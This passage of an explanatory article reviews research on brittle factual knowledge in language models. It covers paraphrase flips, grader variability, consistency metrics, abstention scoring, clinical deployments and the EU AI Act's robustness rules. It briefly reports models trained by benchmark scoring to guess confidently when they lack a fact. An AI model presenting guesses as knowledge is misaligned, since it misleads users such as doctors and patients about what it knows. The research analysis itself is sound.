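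Graders do better on short factual answers. Calderon and colleagues had GPT-5 regrade 4,160 responses that Gemini 2.5 Pro had graded, and the two agreed on 98.2%. Some of the disagreements were over correct answers. GPT-5 rejected "approximately 160 million" for the number of iPhone 11s sold, because the reference was 159.2 million. If a model gave the exact figure under one wording of the question and the rounded figure under another, its knowledge would appear brittle.

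### The same question twice

As the Feynman texts showed, a model can give different outputs for the same question. *JudgeSense* (2026), a test of model graders, warns that a grader's judgments also vary when an identical prompt is repeated. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), differences between prompts accounted for 36% of the variation in how original the responses were, and differences between repeated attempts by the same model accounted for 11%. For fluency, the prompts accounted for only 4% and the repeated attempts for 34%. These percentages won't carry over to factual questions, which have far fewer acceptable answers, but the fluency result shows that random variation can exceed the effect of the prompt.

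*Brittlebench* reports that changes to the input account for up to half of the variance in a model's results. If pᵢ is the share of versions of question i that the model answers correctly, and N is the number of questions, the calculation is

- variation within questions = (1/N) × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)
- variation between questions = the variance of pᵢ
- brittleness = variation within questions / total variation

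A question that the model gets right every time or wrong every time adds nothing to the variation within questions, while one that it gets right half the time adds the most. But random errors and guesses add to this variation just as the effects of wording do. In the extreme case, a model that guesses independently among four options has an expected pᵢ of 0.25 for every question. With enough versions of each question, almost all the variation will be within questions, and the model will have a brittleness score of nearly 100% even though it knows none of the answers. The researchers ran each version only once, so they describe their figure as an upper limit on the effect of wording.

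Repeating each question eight times, as in WikiProfile, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A model needs at least five correct answers to pass. If it has a 50% chance of answering correctly under either of two wordings, it will pass under each wording 36% of the time, and it will pass under one but fail under the other 46% of the time. A tester would need to compare how often results differ between two wordings with how often they differ between two sets of eight answers to the same wording.

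### Lucky first answers

As with the replaced medical options, retesting only the questions that a model first answered correctly exaggerates the losses. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, however they are worded. It gets about 500 right at first, then gets about 250 of those wrong when they are reworded. The tester may conclude that half of the model's knowledge is brittle, although the wording had no effect. If the tester also reworded the other 500 questions, the model would get about 250 of them right.

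Shi and colleagues found a link between internal drift and later errors, but the link is harder to interpret because they selected questions using a single correct answer. In one example, a model correctly named Nickelodeon as the broadcaster of the series *Zoey 101*, then switched to MTV under a different prompt. A large drift could mean that the model knew the answer and lost it, or that it was choosing between two plausible channels from the start.

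A correct first answer from a larger model is also not necessarily better evidence of stability. Between the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, average accuracy on facts and mathematics rose from 78.4% to 81.1%, but the average stability score fell from 0.545 to 0.480.

### Memorised exam questions

When models failed altered versions of published exam questions they had answered correctly, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) suggested instead, in *PertEval*, that the models had memorised the correct options without mastering the knowledge behind them. If so, the original score was too high, and the altered questions revealed missing rather than brittle knowledge.

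One study tested six models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, on four MMLU subjects (college mathematics, world history, professional psychology and professional medicine). It paraphrased each question, reversed the order of the options, changed the option labels and their format, put the options before the question, and asked the model to judge each option separately. It then combined all these changes. GPT-4 Turbo answered 55.5% of the questions correctly in both the original and the combined version, 25.8 points below its original accuracy. Every model did much better than the 6.25% calculated for guessing.

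GPT-4 Turbo often failed by choosing a wrong option as well as the right one. It did this in 12% of its responses to the original questions and 21.7% of its responses to the altered ones. Li and colleagues suggest memorisation as one possible explanation. Partial knowledge could equally explain it, since a model that chooses both glaucoma and cataract has recognised the right answer but failed to rule out a wrong one. Judging each option separately may also encourage a model to accept more of them.

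As a check, they altered questions that the models had already mastered, expecting GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy to stay the same. It did under most of the changes, but putting the options first lowered it by 11.5 points in world history and by an average of 5.7 across the four subjects. The same change caused the largest average loss in the main experiment, 16.4 points. Putting the options first evidently makes questions harder even when most models know the answer, so a wrong answer after that change can't show that a model lacks the knowledge.

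One change to the test format did little more than add a bracket after each option letter, yet Mistral-7B lost 87% of its correct answers. Memorisation does not easily explain this, and the scoring software may have failed to read some of the replies.

Paraphrasing alone gives better evidence. It lowered accuracy for all six models, by an average of 4.1 points. Memorisation would produce such a drop, because the model would have been trained on the answer only with the published wording. If a model's recall just varied with the wording, the published version would have no advantage, and gains and losses should roughly balance. But faulty paraphrases would also lower accuracy. Human raters gave the altered college mathematics questions between 3.6 and 3.9 out of 5 for preserving the knowledge tested, just below the 4.0 that Li and colleagues treated as borderline.

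To separate memorisation from brittle knowledge, a tester would need new questions about the same facts. A model that has only memorised an exam question should fail nearly all of them, while one with brittle knowledge should get some right. The tester could also paraphrase both published questions and unpublished ones of similar difficulty. If paraphrasing lowers accuracy much more on the published questions, memorisation is the more likely cause.

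The same question arises for WikiProfile, which treats completing a memorised Wikipedia passage as evidence that a model has stored the fact. A model might complete the sentence about Love and Money but be unable to use the bassist's name anywhere else. This is less of a concern for the many facts that models recovered by thinking, because they did so without seeing the passage.

### Tests that disagree about what a model knows

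Some methods try to judge whether a model knows an answer without comparing its responses to several wordings, usually so that the model can decline to answer when it doesn't know. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025) compared six of them in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* Three use the probability of the model's answer, a confidence score requested from the model, or a probe trained on its activations. The other three ask the model whether its answer was right, ask whether it needs more information, or add "None of the above" to the options. They tested each method on 1,000 questions from MMLU and 1,000 from HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations.

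Shuffling the options reduced agreement within a method to around 40%. That figure isn't the share of questions with the same verdict. To calculate it, the researchers divided the number of questions judged known both times by the number judged known at least once, did the same for questions judged unknown, and took the harmonic mean, which is pulled towards the lower of the two results. For the probability method with Mistral-7B, the two values were 0.72 and 0.28:

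2 × 0.72 × 0.28 / (0.72 + 0.28) = 0.40

The method gave the same verdict both times on 75% of the questions. It classified about 65% as known both times and 10% as unknown both times. This is only somewhat more consistent than chance, because a method that labeled a random 77% of questions as known each time would agree with itself on about 65% of them.

Different methods sometimes gave the same verdict on just 7% of the questions, whereas two coin flips would agree half the time. Agreement can be this low only if one method calls most questions known while the other calls most of them unknown. One such pair was the confidence score and "None of the above", used with Mistral-7B on HellaSwag. On MMLU, the same pair agreed on 54%.

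Badly chosen cutoffs probably explain much of the worst disagreement. Zhao and colleagues found that the usual procedure for setting them sometimes produced a cutoff of 0.98, which rejects nearly everything, or 0.01, which accepts nearly everything. When they replaced unreasonable cutoffs with 0.5, the confidence method's consistency score on HellaSwag after shuffling rose from 0.05 to 0.48.

They attribute the inconsistency to the methods, arguing that small changes to a prompt should not change a model's knowledge gaps. That is true when knowledge is missing or robust. But if a model's knowledge is brittle, a method may be right to call the answer known under one order of the options and unknown under another. Mistral-7B gave the same answer before and after the options were shuffled on only 66% of the questions that the probability method judged known both times, so the model itself was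 often unstable.

### No effect on average

Calderon and colleagues state that "phrasing is not a factor" in their results, which seems to contradict the studies in which paraphrasing flipped many answers. They compared questions that closely followed Wikipedia's wording with more natural versions and found no significant difference in any of their 104 statistical tests.

Those tests compared overall success rates, in which gains and losses can cancel out, as they did in the earlier paraphrase studies. When *PertEval* reversed the options, Gemini 1.0 Pro got wrong about 20% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, but its overall accuracy rose by 1.2 points. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked Mistral-7B whether its answers to MMLU questions were right. Shuffling the options changed the verdict on 37% of the questions, but the method's score for detecting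 knowledge gaps stayed at 0.50.

The 104 tests could also have missed a modest average effect. To limit false alarms, Calderon and colleagues corrected strictly for multiple tests, so a single difference counted as significant on its own only if the probability of seeing one that large by chance was below about 0.0001. If a test treated the two wordings as separate samples of 2,150 facts, with three quarters answered correctly, it would usually miss a difference of less than about 5 percentage points. Faghih and colleagues found that paraphrasing usually changed average accuracy by no more than that.

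The findings are therefore compatible. Neither style of question was clearly harder overall, so a user can't avoid brittle knowledge by always choosing one of them. To measure how wording affects answers about individual facts, Calderon and colleagues would have to count the facts a model got right under one wording and wrong under the other, then subtract the number expected to differ when the same wording is repeated.

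When a model is nearly always right, fewer flips between right and wrong answers can cancel out and go unnoticed. Golsefid's tests on 100 school mathematics problems show this for surface changes to a question. The scores weight larger changes more heavily, except on the unchanged problems.

| Model | Unchanged | Paraphrased | Typos and other noise | Reformatted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0% | 96.5% | 98.9% | 98.5% |
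| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 91.7% | 93.5% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.3% | 86.7% | 85.3% | 81.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.3% | 68.5% | 47.2% | 73.2% |

The two stronger models, both from 2025, withstood all three kinds of change. After paraphrasing, o4-mini lost only 3.5% of its weighted score to wrong answers, so paraphrasing can't have turned many of its correct answers wrong. Phi-4-mini's average also fell by only about 4 points, but it lost 31.5% to wrong answers, so many more of its answers could have flipped without showing in the average.

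These problems test reasoning more than stored knowledge, because they supply the numbers needed for the answer. A model can also seem robust because it overlooks changes that matter. When Golsefid gave the problems impossible premises, the three commercial models scored only 7% to 8% for recognising this, and usually did the arithmetic anyway.

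## What should each kind of failure change about how a model is used?

A hospital whose model gets the beltrazine question wrong could give it the drug leaflet, train it further, let it decline to answer, make it think for longer, or ask the question in several ways. Which of these will help depends on whether the model ever learned about glaucoma.

| Remedy | If the fact is missing | If the knowledge is brittle |
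|---|---|---|
| Put a document in the prompt | Supplies the fact | Spares the model from recalling it, but wording can still change the answer |
| Train on more facts | Can add the fact | May not improve recall |
| Let the model decline | Prevents a false answer | Prevents a false answer, but can withhold a fact the model has |
| Let the model think | Recovers few facts | Recovers many |
| Ask in several wordings | Can expose a guess, or encourage one | Can expose the problem, and sometimes recovers the fact |
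| Train for consistency | Adds little | Makes correct answers more stable |

### Supplying a missing fact

Retrieval software searches a collection of documents and puts relevant passages in the prompt. It is the most direct remedy for missing knowledge, because the model then only has to read the passages. In Hu and colleagues' test about scientists, for example, supplying profiles removed nearly all the errors. But a search can find nothing useful, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model may then guess anyway.

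Further training can add a fact to the weights, but a single mention may not be enough. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on a model's errors after pretraining on a large body of text. They use the model as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold. The model's rate of false statements is at least about twice this classifier's error rate on an even mix of valid and false statements. No classifier can recognise a birthday missing from its training text, so the model must get some birthdays wrong unless it declines to answer. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the limit implies errors on at least about 20% of birthdays.

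A contraindication is less arbitrary than a birthday because it can often be inferred from the drug's class, so the limit is only a rough guide for medicine. Kalai and colleagues also mention an experiment in which further training on new facts first reduced a model's false answers and later increased them.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

A model should answer "I don't know" when it lacks a fact, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common grading methods discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points per question if it guesses and zero if it declines. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave partial credit. Developers who train their models to do well on such tests may be training them to guess.

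Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper gives this penalty as 2, which doesn't match its formula.) A model that is 60% sure of glaucoma would expect to score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should decline. One that is 90% sure would expect 0.6, so it should answer.

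Kalai and colleagues base their argument on mathematics and a survey of benchmarks. They did not train a model under the new scoring to see whether it guessed less, and they say that existing models may or may not be able to follow such targets. The scoring also can't help with a falsely learned fact, because a model with 95% confidence in a wrong diagnosis of gout will still give it. If the knowledge is brittle, declining is safer than giving a wrong answer, but the doctor misses a fact that a different wording of the question would have produced.

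### Several wordings, one answer

One way to handle brittle knowledge is to ask a question in several wordings and take the most common answer. Faghih and colleagues tested a similar method, taking the most common grade across all wordings of a question. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose for only one of the 13 models, GPT-4.1, by 0.1 points, while GPT-4o's fell from 19.8% to 16.3%. A vote recovers a fact only if the model gives it under more wordings than any other answer, which it often doesn't when knowledge is brittle. Voting on grades also counts all the wrong answers to a question together, so voting on the answers themselves could do better when the wrong ones differ.

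They also tested self-paraphrasing, in which the model writes paraphrases of a question and then answers with all of them in view. Six of the seven models they tested on a subset of SimpleQA gave more correct answers this way. The results are less favourable in the last column of the table, which uses the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose, with a target of 0.5, so each wrong answer cancels out a right one.

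| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% | −10.6 → −8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% | −4.6 → −0.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% | −30.3 → −55.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% | −45.6 → −72.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5% → 1.1% | 2.4% → 21.8% | 97.2% → 77.1% | −1.9 → −20.7 |

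After writing paraphrases, GPT-3.5 declined far less often, which added 3.1 points of correct answers and 28.7 points of wrong ones. It probably lacked most of the facts, so paraphrasing helped it recover little and led it to guess. Only GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 improved their scores when wrong answers were penalised. GPT-4o was the only model that gave fewer correct answers, but its wrong answers fell by more. Self-paraphrasing would have made the other five models worse for a hospital, where a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer.

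### Thinking and consistency training

The evidence for thinking is better. As the WikiProfile tests showed, it recovers many stored facts that a model can't recall directly, but helps with few that the model never stored. It doesn't make answers fully stable, though. Faghih and colleagues still found considerable flipping in models that reasoned at length.

Developers can also train a model to give the same answer to different wordings of a question. Yu and colleagues used their paraphrase-writing model to create training data for Qwen3-8B from SimpleQuestions, one of the two question sets in the table. They then tested Qwen3-8B with eight new paraphrases per question, discarding any that changed the meaning.

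| Questions | Average over wordings | All-wordings accuracy | Best-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions | 21.2% → 26.4% | 6.1% → 16.9% | 38.3% → 35.4% |
| PopQA | 14.3% → 17.0% | 3.8% → 8.1% | 24.3% → 23.0% |

All-wordings accuracy more than doubled on both sets, while best-case accuracy fell slightly. The pattern held when three other models wrote the test paraphrases, so Qwen had not simply adapted to one style of rewording. Yu and colleagues conclude that the training mainly stabilised what the model already knew.

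It did not help with missing facts. The share of SimpleQuestions items that the model got wrong under every wording rose from 61.7% to 64.6%. The model didn't necessarily forget anything, because a model that varies its answers less will also make fewer lucky guesses.

*RoParQ* (2025) also aims to make models more consistent, using multiple-choice questions. It measures consistency by how much accuracy varies across paraphrases. Since a model can be consistently wrong, this score is useful only alongside an accuracy score.

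### Brittle even with the document

Retrieval also helps with brittle knowledge, because a model that can read "contraindicated in glaucoma" doesn't have to recall it. But the wording of the request can affect how the model uses the text. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models the same expert-selected medical documents with questions framed positively or negatively. Across 6,614 pairs of questions, the framing systematically influenced the models' conclusions. The paired questions were not neutral paraphrases, because the framing could suggest an answer, so some of the effect may be deference to the user.

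Neutral rewording seems to do less damage. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B gave the same answer to two wordings of a question about patient records 97.9% of the time, but a small seven-billion-parameter model did so only 43.4% of the time.

Bad paraphrases can make a retrieval system look more brittle than it is. In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), accuracy on questions that require combining several facts was 37.0% with the original wording. Accuracy fell to 27.4% when a model paraphrased the questions without seeing the answers, but only to 36.4% when the model had the answers and could make sure its paraphrases still asked for the same thing. The 36.4% figure doesn't prove that the system was stable, because some of those paraphrases may have hinted at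 the answer, and an average can hide answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, measured how often rewording the instructions flips the label a model picks for the same patient chart. With Llama 3 70B, instructions that gave similar accuracy had very different flip rates, so a hospital that picks its instructions by accuracy alone may pick fragile ones.

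They then had a language model rewrite the instructions repeatedly, looking either for the highest accuracy or for the highest value of

0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × flip rate,

where the flip rate is the share of labels that change between the instructions and three paraphrases of them.

| Task and model | Tuned for accuracy: accuracy / flips | Tuned for both: accuracy / flips |
|---|---|---|
| Does the chart support the request? Llama-4 Maverick | 63.3% / 30.9% | 52.7% / 3.6% |
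| Is this answer correct? Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.0% / 8.9% | 65.3% / 1.8% |
| Is this answer correct? GPT-OSS-20B | 58.0% / 45.3% | 53.3% / 26.2% |
| Which type of multiple sclerosis? GPT-OSS-20B | 87.3% / 17.1% | 88.0% / 15.6% |

Tuning for both reduced flips in eight of nine combinations of task and model, but accuracy fell in seven of those eight. The largest improvement, for Llama-4 Maverick, is the least convincing because the task has only two possible answers, and instructions that led the model to say yes to every request would produce no flips. Its accuracy of 52.7% is low enough that something like this may have happened. Each test also used only 50 examples, so one example changes a score by two points.

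### Agreement as a warning

Even when asking several times doesn't improve the answer, disagreement among the answers can warn a user not to trust it. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) tested how well such warnings work for 16 models. They compared agreement across paraphrases with three other signals: agreement across repeats of the same question, the model's stated confidence, and their own method, which puts a neutral sentence before the question and measures how much the answers shift over 30 attempts. For example, they put "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career." before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019.

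The table gives each signal's AUC for telling correct answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance.

| Signal | Short facts (SimpleQA-Verified) | Arithmetic (SVAMP) | Statistics (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across paraphrases | 0.773 | 0.841 | 0.547 |
| Agreement across repeats | 0.792 | 0.861 | 0.577 |
| Stability after a neutral sentence | 0.823 | 0.917 | 0.597 |
| Stated confidence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.496 |

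Asking the model how confident it was worked about as well as chance. Agreement across paraphrases was a useful signal for short facts but barely better than chance for statistics, where the models gave consistently wrong answers to a cluster of questions. Repeating the question worked slightly better than rewording it on all six benchmarks in the study. Wu and colleagues suspect some paraphrases changed the question's meaning, which would make a model look unsure when it wasn't.

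Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree can't catch an error that the model makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model gives the same wrong answer in its most probable response and in 15 further random samples. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) notes that detectors based on consistency do worse than chance on these errors. This follows almost directly from the definition. The errors all have perfect agreement and some correct answers don't, so a detector that relies on agreement will rank the errors above those correct answers.

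Confident errors are common on hard questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of the GPQA questions in every set of runs, including runs with different prompts. Some of that confidence came from the position of the options rather than their content, and a few questions may have had wrong answer keys.

In medicine, the most consistent model may even be the worst. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) reports that, of the small models tested on clinical questions, Gemma 2 was the most consistent but the least accurate, at 33.0% to 43.5%. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) finds that more consistent models were more vulnerable to known medical mistakes, after adjusting for their medical exam scores. The link held between models but not within a single model, so it doesn't imply that training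 a model for consistency would cause more mistakes.

Agreement between a model's repeated answers is less informative when the model reasons before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same models and collected 74,944 answers. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to a question were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. Suppose a model's wrong answers about beltrazine are split evenly among asthma, gout, epilepsy and kidney failure, so that two of them match 25% of the time. If reasoning shifts 70% of them to gout and leaves 10% on each of the others, two will match 52% of the time. Reasoning can therefore make the remaining errors harder to spot, even as it recovers brittle knowledge.

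Comparing different models catches some of the errors that a single model repeats. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, add two quantities:

- disagreement within the model = 1 − average similarity among its own answers
- extra disagreement with other models = average similarity among its own answers − average similarity between its answers and theirs

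If a model always answers gout and the others always answer glaucoma, its disagreement with itself is zero but its disagreement with the other models is large. On SimpleQA, adding disagreement between models raised the AUC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both starting points are far below the 0.792 that Wu and colleagues report for repeated questions. The studies used different models and ways of comparing answers, so a hospital would have to measure how well the signal works for its own model. Comparing models also fails when they have all learned the same falsehood.

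Another option is to show the user several possible answers. A doctor who sees "glaucoma or cataract" at least knows what to look up. Conformal prediction uses questions with known answers to set a cutoff, so that the set of answers it returns includes the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Rewording the questions can change that rate. In *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a standard method's sets included the right answer for 99.20% of reworded MedMCQA questions. This was well above the target because the sets were larger than necessary, and a set of all four options always includes the right answer. A method that took paraphrases into account stayed at 89.83% with smaller sets. The rate is an average over questions like those used to set the cutoff, so it doesn't guarantee the same reliability for questions about beltrazine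 in particular.

### What an assessor should report

Faghih and colleagues suggest that benchmarks report best-case, average and all-wordings accuracy. In medicine, law or finance, an assessor should look beyond these scores, because models with the same scores can pose very different risks.

| Report | With these details |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the standard wording | Wrong and declined answers separately, and the score that guessing would produce |
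| Best-case and all-wordings accuracy | The number of wordings, since more wordings push the two figures apart |
| Changes when nothing changes | How often the answer differs when the tester repeats the same wording |
| Perturbations used | Examples of each kind, who checked them and how many they rejected |
| Repeated errors | The share of questions that get the same wrong answer every time |
| Worst flips | The full question and answer, with a specialist's judgement of the harm |

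Scores cannot measure the harm in the last row. Two models might each lose ten correct answers out of a hundred when a tester rewords the questions. One might replace them with "ask a pharmacist", which would only delay the patient, while the other might tell a patient with glaucoma that only people with epilepsy must avoid beltrazine, which could cost the patient their sight. A specialist should read every changed answer and judge what would happen if someone acted on it. The assessor should then print the most serious cases in full, so that a hospital can check whether its own staff or patients are likely to word questions that way.

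These figures also help a buyer choose a remedy, because two models that both score 85% on the standard wording, like those in the earlier thousand-question example, can need different ones. If best-case accuracy is no higher than 85%, the model needs documents, further training or permission to decline. If best-case accuracy is much higher than all-wordings accuracy, letting the model think before it answers or training it for consistency is more promising. A failed answer is weak evidence that a model lacks hazardous knowledge, since another wording may bring that knowledge out.

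Some companies already test whether rewording an instruction changes a model's answer. Century Health, where Kolbeinsson and colleagues work, measures how often this happens before releasing new instructions for its chart-reading system, and gives unstable instructions an extra review.

### The legal duty of robustness

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and robust and perform consistently throughout their life. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people use them. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. A medical system that answers "glaucoma" to a doctor and "epilepsy" to a patient would seem to have the kind of inconsistency the article covers. But the article sets no minimum score and doesn't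 explicitly require anyone to test systems with reworded questions.

The duty does not apply yet, because the EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. In the Act's original 2024 text, the Annex III uses include credit scoring and systems that help judges apply the law, and the regulated products include many medical devices. A general chatbot that a patient consults at home may belong to neither group, because the classification depends largely on what the provider intends the system to do.

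Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows the official European standards can presume that it complies with the corresponding rules, but the bodies writing the standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one for high-risk systems, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive. The paper calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they mainly bought time. Until the remaining standards appear, providers will have to decide for themselves which perturbations to test and how many flips to accept.
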